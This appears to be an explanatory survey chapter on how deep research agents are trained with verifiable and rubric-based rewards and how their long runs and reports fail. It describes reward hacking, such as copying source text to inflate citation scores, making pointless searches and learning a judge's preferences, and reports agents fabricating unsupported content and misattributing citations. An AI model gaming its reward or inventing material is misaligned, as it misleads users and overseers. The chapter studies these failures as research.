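Suppose a developer trains a customer-service agent on Mei Davis's return. After each attempt, a program compares the shop's database with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. For questions with short answers, the program compares the agent's answer with an answer key instead. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

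The reward doesn't show which of the agent's steps helped. But over thousands of attempts, useful habits, such as checking an order before changing it, appear more often in the successful ones, and training strengthens these habits without anyone having to describe them beforehand.

The council member's question about desalination has no answer key for the program to check a report against. Rewarding similarity to an example report would penalize an equally good case for a different plan.

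Shao and colleagues had the same difficulty when they collected example runs for fine-tuning DR Tulu. For short questions, they discarded every run whose answer didn't match the key. They couldn't filter runs for long questions this way, because those questions had no key.

### What short-answer training leaves out

Most open research agents have learned from short answers because these are easy to score. In the DR Tulu experiments, researchers asked two of these agents for full reports on the four long-form benchmarks. Search-R1-7B averaged only 14.9, while naive RAG using Qwen3-8B without additional training averaged 36.5. ASearcher-Web-7B averaged 10.3 and scored −13.0 on HealthBench, where harmful answers lose points.

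Neither agent cites its sources, which loses them half the score on ScholarQA, but they also did badly on the other benchmarks. A likely reason is that their training rewarded only the final answer. An agent that correctly names a desalination plant gets the same reward whether or not it can explain why the plant closed, so training doesn't improve its explanations and may make them worse.

Short-answer training doesn't always lead to such a low score. WebExplorer-8B and the 30-billion-parameter Tongyi DeepResearch also learned mainly from short answers, and they averaged 44.4 and 50.0. Search-R1's very low score must also have other causes, such as its underlying model.

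A test of DR Tulu's fine-tuning data gives a cleaner comparison because it used the same model throughout. When Shao and colleagues left out the long-form examples, scores fell substantially on all the long-form benchmarks. Leaving out the short-form examples hardly affected those scores, but it lowered scores on short-answer tests such as 2Wiki.

Developers can also use the answer key to train only the search. *Fathom-DeepResearch* uses verifiable rewards to train one model to search, and a second model with 4 billion parameters turns the search record into a cited report. The search training therefore doesn't require scoring reports. But a model that learns to search for single facts may stop once it has one good cost estimate, even though a report needs several that disagree.

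### A rubric as the reward

DR Tulu scores each report against a rubric written for its question and uses the score as a reward to update the model. It calculates the score as ResearchRubrics does, by adding the weights of the criteria the report meets, with half credit for those it partly meets, and dividing by the sum of the positive weights. The LLM judge is GPT-4.1-mini.

The training method is a variant of group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several reports on the same question. In the standard form of GRPO, a report with score $S_i$ gets the advantage

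$$A_i = \frac{S_i - \bar{S}}{\sigma_S}$$

where $\bar{S}$ is the group's average score and $\sigma_S$ is its standard deviation. Training makes the choices in a report more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the model writes four reports on desalination, and the rubric has three criteria:

| | Weight | Report 1 | Report 2 | Report 3 | Report 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
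| Compares the plant with repairing pipes | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Discusses the risk of an idle plant | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Copies passages from its sources | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Score $S_i$ | | 0.6 | 1.0 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Advantage $A_i$ | | 0.32 | 1.33 | −1.45 | −0.19 |

Report 4's score, for example, is (3 + 1 − 2) / 5, or 0.4. The average is 0.475, so training would strengthen reports 1 and 2 and weaken the others. Without the criterion on copying, report 4 would score 0.8 and report 1 would still score 0.6. The average would be 0.675, so training would strengthen report 4, including its copying, and weaken report 1.

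### Criteria that change during training

The method needs good criteria for every question. Shao and colleagues trained on about 9,000 questions, far too many for experts to write the criteria by hand. A language model can write criteria from memory, but they tend to be vague, such as "discuss benchmarks" instead of "mention benchmarks A and B". Another model classified only 22% of the criteria written from memory as specific, compared with 56% of those written after a web search.

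Their method, reinforcement learning with evolving rubrics, starts from a search and then keeps revising the criteria:

1. Before training, the software searches the web for each question, and GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria from the results. These stay in use for the whole run.
2. At each training step, the model researches the question several times and writes several reports.
3. GPT-4.1 reads these reports together, along with what each search found and the existing criteria. It adds positive criteria for strengths or new information that the existing ones miss, and negative criteria for bad habits. Its instructions ask for one to five new criteria, or none if the existing ones are enough.
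4. The judge scores each report on all the criteria, and GRPO updates the model.
5. The software checks how much the reports' scores varied on each added criterion. It removes any on which all the reports scored the same, and keeps only the criteria with the most variation, up to a fixed number.

In the desalination example, the initial search might find nothing about idle plants. If the agent found the page about the idle plant while working on one of the four reports, GPT-4.1 could add a criterion for that risk, and later reports would earn credit for discussing it. Once every report did so, the criterion would raise all the scores equally and no longer affect the advantages, so the software would remove it.

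The method works partly because GPT-4.1 has more information when comparing the reports than the model had when writing any one of them. It can detect that one report includes an important study that is missing from the others, even if it couldn't have found the study itself.

But a study can't become a criterion if neither the initial search nor any report found it. The fifth step also removes criteria that every report failed, which may include the ones the model most needs to learn to meet. The model couldn't have learned from those through GRPO anyway, because GRPO needs at least one report that does better than the others.

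### Copying and other shortcuts

A model can raise its reward without getting better at the task, known as reward hacking. DR Tulu gives the example of a model copying text word for word to improve its citation scores.

Its training adds smaller rewards for citations, searching and format to the rubric score. For citations, a judge checks whether the cited text supports each claim and whether it is relevant, and the software combines the two verdicts into an F1 score. The average F1 score makes up 60% of the citation reward, and the share of citations that refer to text the agent retrieved makes up the other 40%.

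A report with ten cited claims, all with real and relevant citations, would get a citation reward of 0.96 if the sources fully supported eight claims and partly supported two. A report made up of sentences copied from its sources, each with the correct citation, would get 1.0 even if it didn't answer the question, so training on this reward alone would favor copying. When GPT-4.1 detects copied text in the reports, it can add a negative criterion that penalizes copying.

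The search reward is just as easy to exploit. It increases with each search up to the third, so an agent could get the full reward by making three pointless queries.

Shao and colleagues also saw an unanticipated shortcut when they trained Qwen3-8B repeatedly on one request, to write a survey of RAG. They started with a single criterion about mentioning the first RAG paper, and some answers contained Python code. Nothing in a fixed rubric discouraged this, but the evolving rubric gained a criterion against irrelevant code, and the code became less common. The demonstration was small and involved no searching, so it shows how the correction works but not how reliably.

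The citation reward seems to have mattered little. When the researchers split one training run into two, one with the reward and one without, the results were comparable. The main run used it only for the first 650 steps.

### What reinforcement learning added

Reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's scores by at least 6.4 points (on DeepResearch Bench) and at most 16.0 points (on ScholarQA). The table also shows the model's scores after 1,000 training steps, once with the GPT-4.1 models writing and judging the criteria and once with Qwen3-8B doing both.

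| | ScholarQA | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 | 54.5 |
| 1,000 steps, GPT-4.1 models | 85.8 | 42.2 | 70.2 | 40.1 | 59.6 |
| 1,000 steps, Qwen3-8B | 85.3 | 39.7 | 69.2 | 39.1 | 58.3 |
| Final model, GPT-4.1 models | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 | 65.6 |

Most of the improvement on ScholarQA came in the first 1,000 steps, while the other three benchmarks improved mostly after that. A developer who stopped at 1,000 steps would have concluded that the method hardly helps on DeepResearch Bench.

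Qwen3-8B, the model that DR Tulu started from, did almost as well as the GPT-4.1 models at writing and judging criteria, so the improvement doesn't depend on knowledge from a stronger judge. But the earlier fine-tuning did use a stronger model, GPT-5, which wrote most of the examples.

Fine-tuning remained useful as a first stage. Applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen3-8B raised its scores substantially, but the resulting model still did worse than one fine-tuned on only 5% of the examples before reinforcement learning.

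Shao and colleagues also compared types of criteria in shorter runs of 500 steps, keeping the criteria fixed during training. The model's average score started at 54.7 and rose to 54.8 with a single general rubric for all questions, 55.6 with criteria written from memory, and 56.7 with criteria based on a search. In a longer comparison, updating the search-based criteria during training added at most about 2 points, and the gap grew as training went on. Most of the benefit therefore came from criteria that the researchers could have written once and left unchanged. Updating them also requires GPT-4.1 to read a batch of reports at every step.

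The fine-tuning took 136 GPU-hours and the reinforcement learning took about 27,000, which would be about 70 days if it ran on 16 GPUs throughout. The finished model costs roughly $0.002 per ScholarQA question, and only $0.00008 of that is for search tools because its paper search is free.

### DR Tulu 2 and simulated search

Training also requires a lot of searching. A single training run can make about 10 million queries, according to *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published in December 2026 by Ai2, the nonprofit institute that led the DR Tulu work. For the original model, search fees were around $5,000 per run. Commercial search services also limit how many queries a customer can send per second, so beyond some point adding GPUs doesn't make training faster.

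Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, replaced live search with a local copy of part of the web. Their software, DR-Anything, builds the training tasks and the search environment together:

1. The developer supplies a collection of documents and as few as 100 starting points, such as company names or user questions.
2. A deep research agent explores the collection from each starting point, then writes a question and the means of grading an answer.
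3. The software predicts which queries an agent might try for that question, runs them once on the real web, and adds the resulting pages to the local collection.

The agent that writes the question has already read the documents, so it knows what a good answer should contain, as GPT-4.1 did in the original method. The third step adds irrelevant pages, so the agent being trained can follow unhelpful leads. On the same questions, training with these added pages gave better results than training on a fixed corpus such as Wikipedia.

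Waiting for searches took an average of 0.8 seconds per attempt at a task, compared with 186 seconds on the live web. Search fees fell from $4,548 to $17.52. The researchers used the savings to train on longer investigations, with up to 150 tool calls per attempt. They trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on general web search, science and finance, without any example runs from a stronger model.

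Chen and colleagues found no loss in accuracy on the live web from training in a simulation, although earlier studies had found that agents trained on local search did worse on the real web. Across three subject areas, accuracy on the live web averaged 27.5% before training, 35.4% after training on the live web, and 38.2% after training in the simulation. The 2.8-point difference is too small to show that simulation is better, but any loss from using it is probably small.

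Agents that trained with a weaker retriever also searched more persistently and were more accurate on the live web than agents that trained with a strong encoder. Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2*, a French news report, identifies the local search method as BM25. A plausible explanation is that a strong retriever often finds the answer on the first few tries, so the agent gets little practice at rewording a failed query or following an indirect lead. Such practice would help agents that tend to stop searching too early. This doesn't imply that a weak retriever is better after training.

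### Mostly short answers again

DR Tulu 2's results provide much less evidence about report writing than the original model's did. Local Model Watch's *DR-Tulu2-4B* (2026) lists the model's scores on ten benchmarks, which average 49.3, compared with 30.8 before training and 67.9 for GPT-6.1 Sol. At least five of the ten, including BrowseComp, GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, ask for short answers or lists. Only the DeepResearch Bench II score, 41.3, is labeled as a rubric score.

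In the LongCat team's tests, the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini products scored between 46.7 and 48.2 on that benchmark. If the two teams used similar settings, a 4-billion-parameter model came within about seven points of these products, which is impressive. But the report score makes up only a tenth of the average, so a developer who wants a report writer should look at that score separately.

Huawei Cloud's *SearchArt* (2026) trained an agent on both kinds of task. To create report tasks, its developers found high-quality answers and had a model infer the questions from them. The agent, built on a 27-billion-parameter model, scored 70.06 on BrowseComp and 52.55 on DeepResearch Bench, where the original DR Tulu scored about seven points lower. Training on both kinds of task evidently doesn't prevent good results on either. But the agent writes reports in a workflow with a planner and parallel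 chapter writers, so it is unclear how much the training contributed to the 52.55.

### Learning criteria from people's choices

In all these methods, the criteria for a good report come from a language model. In February 2026, Lv and colleagues proposed learning them from people instead. Choosing the better of two reports is much quicker than writing a rubric for every question, so they collected people's choices and trained a model to turn them into criteria.

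They generated more than 5,000 research questions and two reports for each, discarding weak reports so that the choices would be difficult. Sixteen experts, all with at least a master's degree, then compared the reports. At least three experts judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers used these choices to train a rubric generator, a model that reads a question and writes weighted criteria for it. Its reward is

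$$R = a\,P + b\,Q + F$$

Here $P$ is 1 if the criteria score the experts' preferred report above the other, and −1 otherwise. $Q$ is an LLM judge's rating of the criteria, and $F$ subtracts a point if software can't read the output. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance between $P$ and $Q$.

If the preferred desalination report scored 0.71 under the criteria and the other scored 0.70, $P$ would be 1, and if the scores were reversed, it would be −1. Even a useless rubric would score the preferred report higher about half the time, so a single pair provides very little training signal, and the generator needs thousands of pairs.

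On pairs held back from training, the learned criteria matched the experts' choice more reliably than general criteria or those from a model that was only prompted. Lv and colleagues then used the generator's criteria as rewards for training research agents, which improved DeepResearch Bench scores for both a simple ReAct agent and a multi-agent workflow.

Human choices are a more independent standard than a language model's opinion, but they have weaknesses. The benchmark studies found that experts often disagree about reports. Lv and colleagues asked their experts to consider usefulness, coherence, completeness and fit to the question. That list omits accuracy, although an earlier filter removed reports with obvious factual errors. A generator trained on these choices could learn to reward a report that reads well but contains a subtle mistake.

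Judging also takes a lot of compute, whereas checking a short answer against a key takes almost none. The agents trained on 32 GPUs, while another 192 ran the large model that scored reports and criteria.

### Better research or a better impression

A model trained on rubrics may become a better researcher, or it may only learn what a judge likes to read. The best evidence for real improvement comes from short-answer tests. DR Tulu's reinforcement learning used only long-form questions, yet its average on three of these tests rose from 58.0 to 61.3. Most of the gain was on WebWalkerQA, where its score rose from 31.9 to 39.0. A judge compares these answers with a key, so a polished style doesn't help, and the model must have become better at finding or using information.

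The benchmarks use different judges from those the model trained with, and the model improved under those judges too. When Shao and colleagues replaced the rubric scores with random rewards, the results were worse, so the criteria themselves made a difference.

The final model answered 47 questions from medical experts about disease-causing gene variants, a subject it hadn't specifically trained on. It did substantially better than the untrained Qwen3-8B on all four measures, including whether the sources supported its claims. The comparison didn't include the version that had only been fine-tuned, so the improvement may come from the fine-tuning.

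Other results suggest that the models may have adapted to the training questions and judge rather than become better at writing reports in general. In the 500-step runs with search-based criteria, the ScholarQA score rose by 9.4 points, while the other three scores changed by +0.4, −1.7 and −0.1. Those runs trained only on questions about scientific literature, which is also ScholarQA's subject. Shao and colleagues also found that the models with the highest training rewards didn't always do best on the benchmarks, and they suspect that some models had learned the training judge's preferences.

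The rubric judge also receives only the question, the report and one criterion, not the sources. A false cost for desalinated water therefore lowers the rubric score only if a criterion covers that figure or the judge can recognize the error without the sources. The long-form benchmarks also use written criteria and LLM judges, so a model that has learned to mention many relevant points explicitly could score higher on all of them without researching the question any better.

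Training on rubrics therefore probably teaches a model something about research, but more about writing reports. Scores rose 3.3 points on short answers and 11 on reports, although the two scales aren't directly comparable. Much of what the model learned about writing is useful, because users also want reports that cover the alternatives and cite sources. To measure the two effects separately, researchers could give the fine-tuned and final models the same pages and ask experts to grade the reports. Any difference in grades would come from how the models used the pages, since neither would have searched for them.

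## Where long runs go wrong

A developer can't tell from a score whether an agent wrote a bad report because it searched badly, misread a page or forgot what the user had asked. To find out, someone has to read the trace or have a language model read it. Several groups did this in 2026, mostly for runs that ended in a short answer. Yu and colleagues also examined runs that ended in a report.

### Tool errors and research errors

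Yu and colleagues sort errors into two levels. System-level errors are problems with a tool call. The agent may write a call the software can't read, name a tool that doesn't exist, choose the wrong tool, or try to open a page that blocks automated visitors. Task-level errors are research failures that can happen even when every tool works, such as giving up too soon or ignoring a useful passage.

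GPT-5 assigned the labels at both levels. For system-level errors, a program extracted each tool call together with the reasoning before it, and GPT-5 then judged whether the call matched that reasoning. In one case the agent's reasoning was "Open the page", but it entered the page's address in the search tool, which returns only a list of results. For task-level errors, people read a sample of traces and drew up the categories, and GPT-5 then applied them to all the runs.

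### Faulty steps and correct answers

The system-level counts cover MiroThinker-30B's deep search runs.

| | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | GAIA | XBench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per task | 46.7 | 61.7 | 42.3 | 43.8 |
| Steps without a system-level error (%) | 75.1 | 78.8 | 27.9 | 62.8 |
| Correct answers (%) | 17.0 | 42.0 | 63.1 | 73.0 |

Across all four benchmarks, only 120 of 19,574 steps had a call that was unreadable or had bad arguments. But the model often picked the wrong tool for its purpose. These mismatches made up 64% of all errors, and blocked pages made up another 16%.

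An average GAIA run had about 31 faulty steps out of 42, yet the agent answered 63% of the questions correctly. Yu and colleagues conclude that agents often recover by adjusting and trying again. This makes sense for most tool errors, because a bad call usually wastes one step and the agent can see that the result isn't what it needed. The two benchmarks with the cleanest runs also had the fewest correct answers, so question difficulty evidently matters much more than the number of bad calls.

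But the 27.9% may be too low. The paper describes the agent as having two tools, while the judge's instructions list seven, including one for reading Wikipedia pages. If the agent had only two, GPT-5 may have marked it down for not using tools it didn't have. In one recorded call, though, the agent used a setting that belongs to the Wikipedia tool, which suggests that it had been told about the others. The paper also doesn't compare runs with many and few bad calls on the same benchmark, so the errors may still have prevented some correct answers.

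A run can succeed even when the agent doesn't correct all its mistakes. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) studied 2,790 short-answer runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They counted only errors that affected the path to the answer, such as treating an unsupported guess as a fact, and excluded failed searches and mistakes that the agent corrected. Experts checked every label. Even so, 36.9% of the successful runs contained such an error.

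If an agent reaches the right name through a bad inference, a user who wants only the name may not mind. But a report often includes the agent's inferences, and its readers may rely on them.

### Stopping too early and searching badly

Yu and colleagues compared the task-level errors of MiroThinker-30B and GPT-5-mini in deep search, using the same agent framework for both. Each benchmark had 100 tasks, except GAIA, which had 103. The first four numeric columns show numbers of runs.

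| Benchmark | Stopped too early: MiroThinker | Stopped too early: GPT-5-mini | Ineffective queries: MiroThinker | Ineffective queries: GPT-5-mini | Correct: MiroThinker (%) | Correct: GPT-5-mini (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 4 | 20 | 47 | 41 | 17 | 15 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 1 | 38 | 25 | 20 | 42 | 29 |
| GAIA | 12 | 41 | 3 | 3 | 63 | 56 |
| XBench-DS | 1 | 75 | 4 | 3 | 73 | 41 |

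Premature stopping means answering before collecting all the necessary evidence. GPT-5-mini did this in 174 runs and MiroThinker in 18. Yu and colleagues describe MiroThinker as the opposite, a model that keeps going but writes poor queries. MiroThinker clearly does keep going, but its poor queries are less distinctive, because GPT-5-mini had almost as many runs with ineffective queries. MiroThinker differed more in overlooking evidence it had already found (50 runs to GPT-5-mini's 6) and in wasting steps on irrelevant pages (26 to 5). Persistence probably explains some of this difference, since an agent that quits early has fewer chances to overlook anything.

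MiroThinker got more answers right on every benchmark, so persistence seems to have been the less harmful fault. But an agent can persist for too long. *KARL* (2026) describes a run in which GLM 4.5 Air kept checking details until it had used all 200 steps, and never answered.

The judge saw the correct answer when it labeled these runs, so it could tell more easily than the agent that the agent had stopped too early. Showing the judge the answer also weakens one of the paper's conclusions, that models with more error-free runs answer more questions correctly. The judge's instructions define a successful run partly by whether the agent found everything in the correct answer, so error-free runs and correct answers were bound to rise together.

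Agents also stop early on other kinds of tasks. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) gave agents whole research projects, including the experiments. In one run, Qwen3.7-Max wrote a hypothesis, said it was "Ready for your next instruction", and ended after about 65 seconds without running any code. No user was there to reply, though stopping for one would be reasonable in a conversation.

*Don't Stop Early* (2026) proposes writing down what would count as enough evidence before each research step begins. The desalination agent might have to find cost estimates from three operating plants before leaving the cost section. This would prevent some early stops, although someone still has to choose sensible conditions.

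### Three errors in report writing

For reports, Yu and colleagues ran two open-source frameworks, Open Deep Research with GPT-5 and Step-DeepResearch with Step-3.5-Flash, on the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. The judge looked for three kinds of task-level error, and a run could have more than one.

Goal drift occurs when an agent gradually loses track of the user's request. As the agent reads more, the material it has collected crowds out the original instructions, and it ends up ignoring an important constraint or the format the user wanted. The paper has no worked example, but this could happen with the desalination question. If the council member asks for a recommendation within a stated budget, the agent might read 17 pages on membranes and energy use, then write a competent survey of desalination technology with no recommendation or mention of the budget.

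Contradiction neglect is the failure to deal with sources that disagree, often because the agent relies on whichever it read first. In one task, an agent had to determine whether an airport with 500,000 passengers a year can have a measurable effect on the local economy. A search result gave direct spending linked to Rapid City's airport as $295 million in 2023, but the agent's report gave $153 million and didn't mention the other figure. The two numbers may measure different things, but readers need to know that both exist.

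Synthesis hallucination occurs when an agent fills a gap with content that its retrieved sources don't support. The same airport report credited Dane County's airport with 5,512 direct jobs and $425.3 million in wages, although the agent had failed to open the study it cited. The figures could be correct, because the model may have learned them in training, but the report wrongly presents them as findings from a source the agent hadn't read.

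| Runs out of 100 | Open Deep Research | Step-DeepResearch |
|---|---|---|
| No task-level error | 44 | 13 |
| Goal drift | 51 | 7 |
| Contradiction neglect | 10 | 23 |
| Synthesis hallucination | 25 | 80 |
| RACE score | 53.6 | 48.0 |

Open Deep Research often strayed from the request, while Step-DeepResearch kept to it but made up missing information. Yu and colleagues suggest that Step-DeepResearch filled in the required structure even when it lacked the facts. If so, an instruction to follow the user's format more strictly might keep Open Deep Research closer to the request but cause Step-DeepResearch to make up more.

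They also warn that contradiction neglect and synthesis hallucination form a dangerous combination in Step-DeepResearch, where 18 runs had both. Chance alone would produce about that many, because 23 runs had contradiction neglect and 80% of all runs had synthesis hallucination. The link is stronger in Open Deep Research, where 9 runs had both and chance would predict between 2 and 3. However, only ten of its runs had contradiction neglect, which is too few to say much about the reason for the link.

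The two frameworks in this comparison used different models, so either the framework or the model could explain the difference. GPT-5 was also the only judge, so it graded reports it had written for Open Deep Research, and the paper doesn't report how often people agreed with its labels. Running both frameworks on both models, with a second judge, would be a fairly easy way to address these problems.

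Growing context is a plausible explanation for goal drift, but it is also untested. Nobody varied the length of the runs or tried repeating the user's request just before the agent wrote the report. *Mr.LHDR* (2026), which used a language model to label 17,409 failed checklist items from 25 systems, cautions that such labels describe failures but don't establish their causes.

Open Deep Research scored 53.6 on RACE, better than the benchmark's reference reports, even though the judge found drift in half of its runs. Perhaps many of these were small departures, such as a missed formatting instruction, or perhaps RACE doesn't penalize drift very heavily. The paper's counts don't separate minor drift, such as a missing table, from serious drift, such as answering the wrong question.

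### Other studies of failed reports

Two other studies of report-writing agents used different categories. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) developed 14 failure categories from about 1,000 reports. Five language models proposed categories, and experts helped refine them. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checked each individual action and claim as six systems, including the products from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity, planned, searched and summarized.

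The table matches the closest categories. The units differ, so the numbers are not comparable across a row.

| Problem | Yu and colleagues | OPPO's team | Zhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing part of the request | Goal drift, in 51 and 7 of 100 runs | Misunderstood requirements, 10.6% of failures; wrong format or style, 10.7% | Neglected restrictions, 4 to 28% of the parts of a question |
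| Unsupported content | Synthesis hallucination, in 25 and 80 of 100 runs | Fabrication, 19.0% of failures | Fabricated claims |
| Poor use of conflicting or varied evidence | Contradiction neglect, in 10 and 23 of 100 runs | Poor integration, 2.9% of failures; missing verification, 8.7% | Relevant passages left unused |
| Building on an earlier error | No category | No category | 0.2 to 1.8% of planned actions |

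All three studies found unsupported content and missed instructions, which is good evidence that these problems are common and not specific to one framework. The studies classify the same failure differently. The OPPO team describes an agent that had to rank the ten leading research groups in quantum networking, but wrote a detailed ranking method without naming a single group. The team classifies this as misunderstanding the request, but a reader with only the report couldn't rule out that the agent understood the request and later drifted from it. The trace might show which happened, because an agent that drifted would have had the ranking in its early plan.

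Zhan and colleagues similarly distinguish neglecting a restriction from going off course. If a user asks for full-time jobs and the agent searches for jobs of any kind, it has neglected a restriction. An agent goes off course when it moves to another subject. In the five systems whose plans were visible, only 0.4 to 3.9% of actions went off course, and neglect was usually much more common. The researchers chose tasks that tended to cause errors, so the rates would probably be lower in ordinary use.

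The OPPO study also shows how a plan can lead an agent to make things up. Perplexity's agent had to review 20 years of research on corrosion inhibitors using statistics from publication databases. It planned 11 chapters, found that it couldn't access the databases, and wrote all 11 with invented material. A human researcher would have told the client or changed the plan.

Some of the OPPO tasks made fabrication more likely. One required interviews with five to eight industry experts, which a system that only searches and writes cannot conduct. An honest agent would have to leave part of that task undone, so the 19% figure for fabrication may overstate how often agents invent things when a task is feasible.

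### Early errors

An agent that misunderstands the question at the start may spend the rest of the run researching the wrong thing. In *EMBERS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) manually reviewed 384 failed short-answer runs to find the first error that the agent never corrected. In 65.6% of the runs, that error came when the agent broke the question into smaller ones. It came during the search in 24.2%, including 11.2% in which a relevant page was unreadable, and during the final reasoning in 10.2%. In one run, the agent needed to know when the story of *American Pie 4* takes place but shortened this to "American Pie 4 story time", which could just as well lead to the release date.

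*Explore Before Committing* (2026) similarly attributes about 78% of failed BrowseComp runs to poor exploration, often before the agent had found a reliable direction. But Wang and colleagues found that the error rate per step was highest in steps where agents made decisions or finalized the answer. These results are compatible because the *EMBERS* study counts only the first lasting error in each failed run, which favors early stages, while Wang and colleagues also count later errors.

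How far early errors spread through a report is less certain. Zhan and colleagues describe a domino effect, and report that in Gemini's and OpenAI's systems more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. But a similar share would be expected by chance, because if two errors fall at random points in a run, the earlier one will be in the first third 56% of the time. Few planned actions rested on an earlier false claim (see table), although errors can also spread between claims without affecting the plan.

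Their evidence about attention is more persuasive. Agents used fewer of the passages they retrieved late in a run, even when those passages were more relevant. Among the most relevant material, they ignored 83.6% of the points that appeared in only a few passages, compared with 74.4% of the points that many passages repeated. In the desalination example, ten pages might discuss the cost of building a plant, while only one mentions the plant that stood idle. The agent would be especially likely to leave out the idle plant if it opened that page near the end of its run.

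### Which errors RAG and tool-calling agents share

Goal drift is unlikely in one-pass RAG because no long history builds up between the request and the answer. The model also has no earlier conclusions to build on. It can still overlook part of the question, ignore a disagreement between two chunks, or add a claim that no retrieved chunk supports.

Tool-calling agents share most of the system-level errors, because they depend on the same kind of calls. They can also stop too early. In *CAVEAT* (2026), agents shopped in simulated stores that could influence which products appeared first. In all 50 of its failed runs on the hardest tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol viewed only the first of 88 pages of results and bought an acceptable product when a later page had a better one.

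Agents can also drift from their goal in long tool-calling runs. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) asked agents to maximize profits in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models mostly kept to this goal under pressure, but often abandoned it when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. A customer like Mei Davis can correct the agent she is talking to at her next turn, but a deep research agent may work for half an hour without hearing from the user.

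*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested how tool-calling agents react when a tool goes wrong. Six models attempted 24 tasks in areas such as file systems, travel bookings and stock trading, and the test software introduced at most one fault per run. When the tool returned an error message, the agents treated it as a problem in 91.3% of runs. When it returned a plausible but wrong value, such as a number off by 20 to 60%, they did so in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of runs in which nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% figure overstates their ability to spot bad values. Asking them to check every result didn't help.

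Differences in how visible problems are probably explain much of the pattern in Yu and colleagues' traces. When a page is blocked or a tool doesn't exist, the agent sees the failure and tries something else. An outdated cost estimate looks like a current one, so the agent has to compare sources to notice the problem, a step it skips in cases of contradiction neglect.

*Beyond Function Calling* (2026) found that agents could usually cope with a faulty tool once they knew what was wrong. A short hint describing the fault recovered roughly 60 to 80% of the accuracy they had lost. The researchers could write these hints because they had designed the faults. Someone would have to check a misleading web page before they could write a similar hint about it.

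## Claim-by-claim audits of reports

A reader without access to the agent's trace can still open the pages that a report cites. A claim-by-claim audit does this systematically. A person or a language model splits the report into separate statements and checks whether the sources support each one. FACT, the citation check in DeepResearch Bench, is a simple audit of this kind. Other audits also examine statements without citations, and some look for evidence that the agent retrieved but left out.

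### A true statement with the wrong citation

In this invented example, the desalination report has four sentences about the idle plant, each making one claim: the plant cost $400 million to build, it then stood idle for six years, residents paid $30 million a year during that time to keep it ready, and most of them came to regret building it. The first three sentences each have a citation. The agent had retrieved and listed three sources on the plant: its owner's annual report, a newspaper article and a state treasury report.

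| Statement | Source cited | Sources that support it |
|---|---|---|
| The plant cost $400 million | Annual report | Annual report, treasury report |
| It stood idle for six years | Newspaper | Newspaper, treasury report |
| Residents paid $30 million a year | Newspaper | Treasury report |
| Most residents regretted building it | None | None |

The $30 million figure is correct, and the agent read a source that contains it. But the citation is a misattribution, because it points to a newspaper article that doesn't mention the figure. The link works and the article is about the right plant, so a reader who only glances at it will probably trust the figure. A reader who looks for the figure there may conclude that the agent made it up. Neither will see the treasury report, which might explain that half the money went to a loan the city would have owed even if the plant had been running.

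Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, turn tables like this one into scores. Let $C_{ij}$ be 1 if statement $i$ cites source $j$, and $F_{ij}$ be 1 if source $j$ supports statement $i$. Both are otherwise 0. Then

$$\text{citation accuracy} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum C_{ij}} \qquad \text{citation thoroughness} = \frac{\sum C_{ij}F_{ij}}{\sum F_{ij}}$$

Two of the three citations are right, so citation accuracy is 67%. Of the five pairs in which a source supports a statement, the report cites two, so thoroughness is 40%. One good source is often enough, so low thoroughness isn't necessarily bad. One of the four statements, or 25%, has no support in any listed source.

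*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) also calculates the share of all claims that the cited pages support, which here is two out of four, or 50%. An agent could raise its citation accuracy by leaving doubtful claims uncited, but that wouldn't raise this second score.

Misattribution is a different problem from citing a source that doesn't exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) makes this distinction and focuses on web addresses that don't exist. A program can often find those by trying the link, but finding a misattribution requires reading the page. *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), a study of AI tools for legal research, counts a response as a hallucination if it makes a false statement or falsely asserts that a source supports a statement. It objects to LexisNexis's promise of "hallucination-free" linked citations, which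 was true only in the sense that the links led to real documents.

Automatic checkers can catch at least some misattributions. *ScientistCrew* (2026) tested a system that writes and checks scientific papers by planting errors. In one, a sentence about robust loss functions cited a paper on loss correction, a related but different method. The citation checker caught every planted miscitation in all three repetitions and raised no false alarms about the other citations. However, planted errors may be easier to recognize than those that agents make themselves.

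### Why a RAG answer is easier to check

The utility's RAG answer used eight chunks, so if it makes ten statements, the checker has at most 80 pairs of statements and chunks to consider. In the *DeepTRACE* audit, OpenAI's deep research averaged about 142 statements and 18 sources per answer, which makes roughly 2,600 pairs, and each source was a whole web page rather than a chunk.

The RAG builder can also save the exact chunks given to the model, whereas a web page may change after a deep research agent reads it. About 15% of the web addresses in *DeepTRACE* led to a paywall or an unavailable page. A deep research agent's sources also differ more from one another. For example, a plant owner's "cost of water" may exclude loan payments that a treasury report includes, so a checker has to understand both documents to tell whether they disagree.

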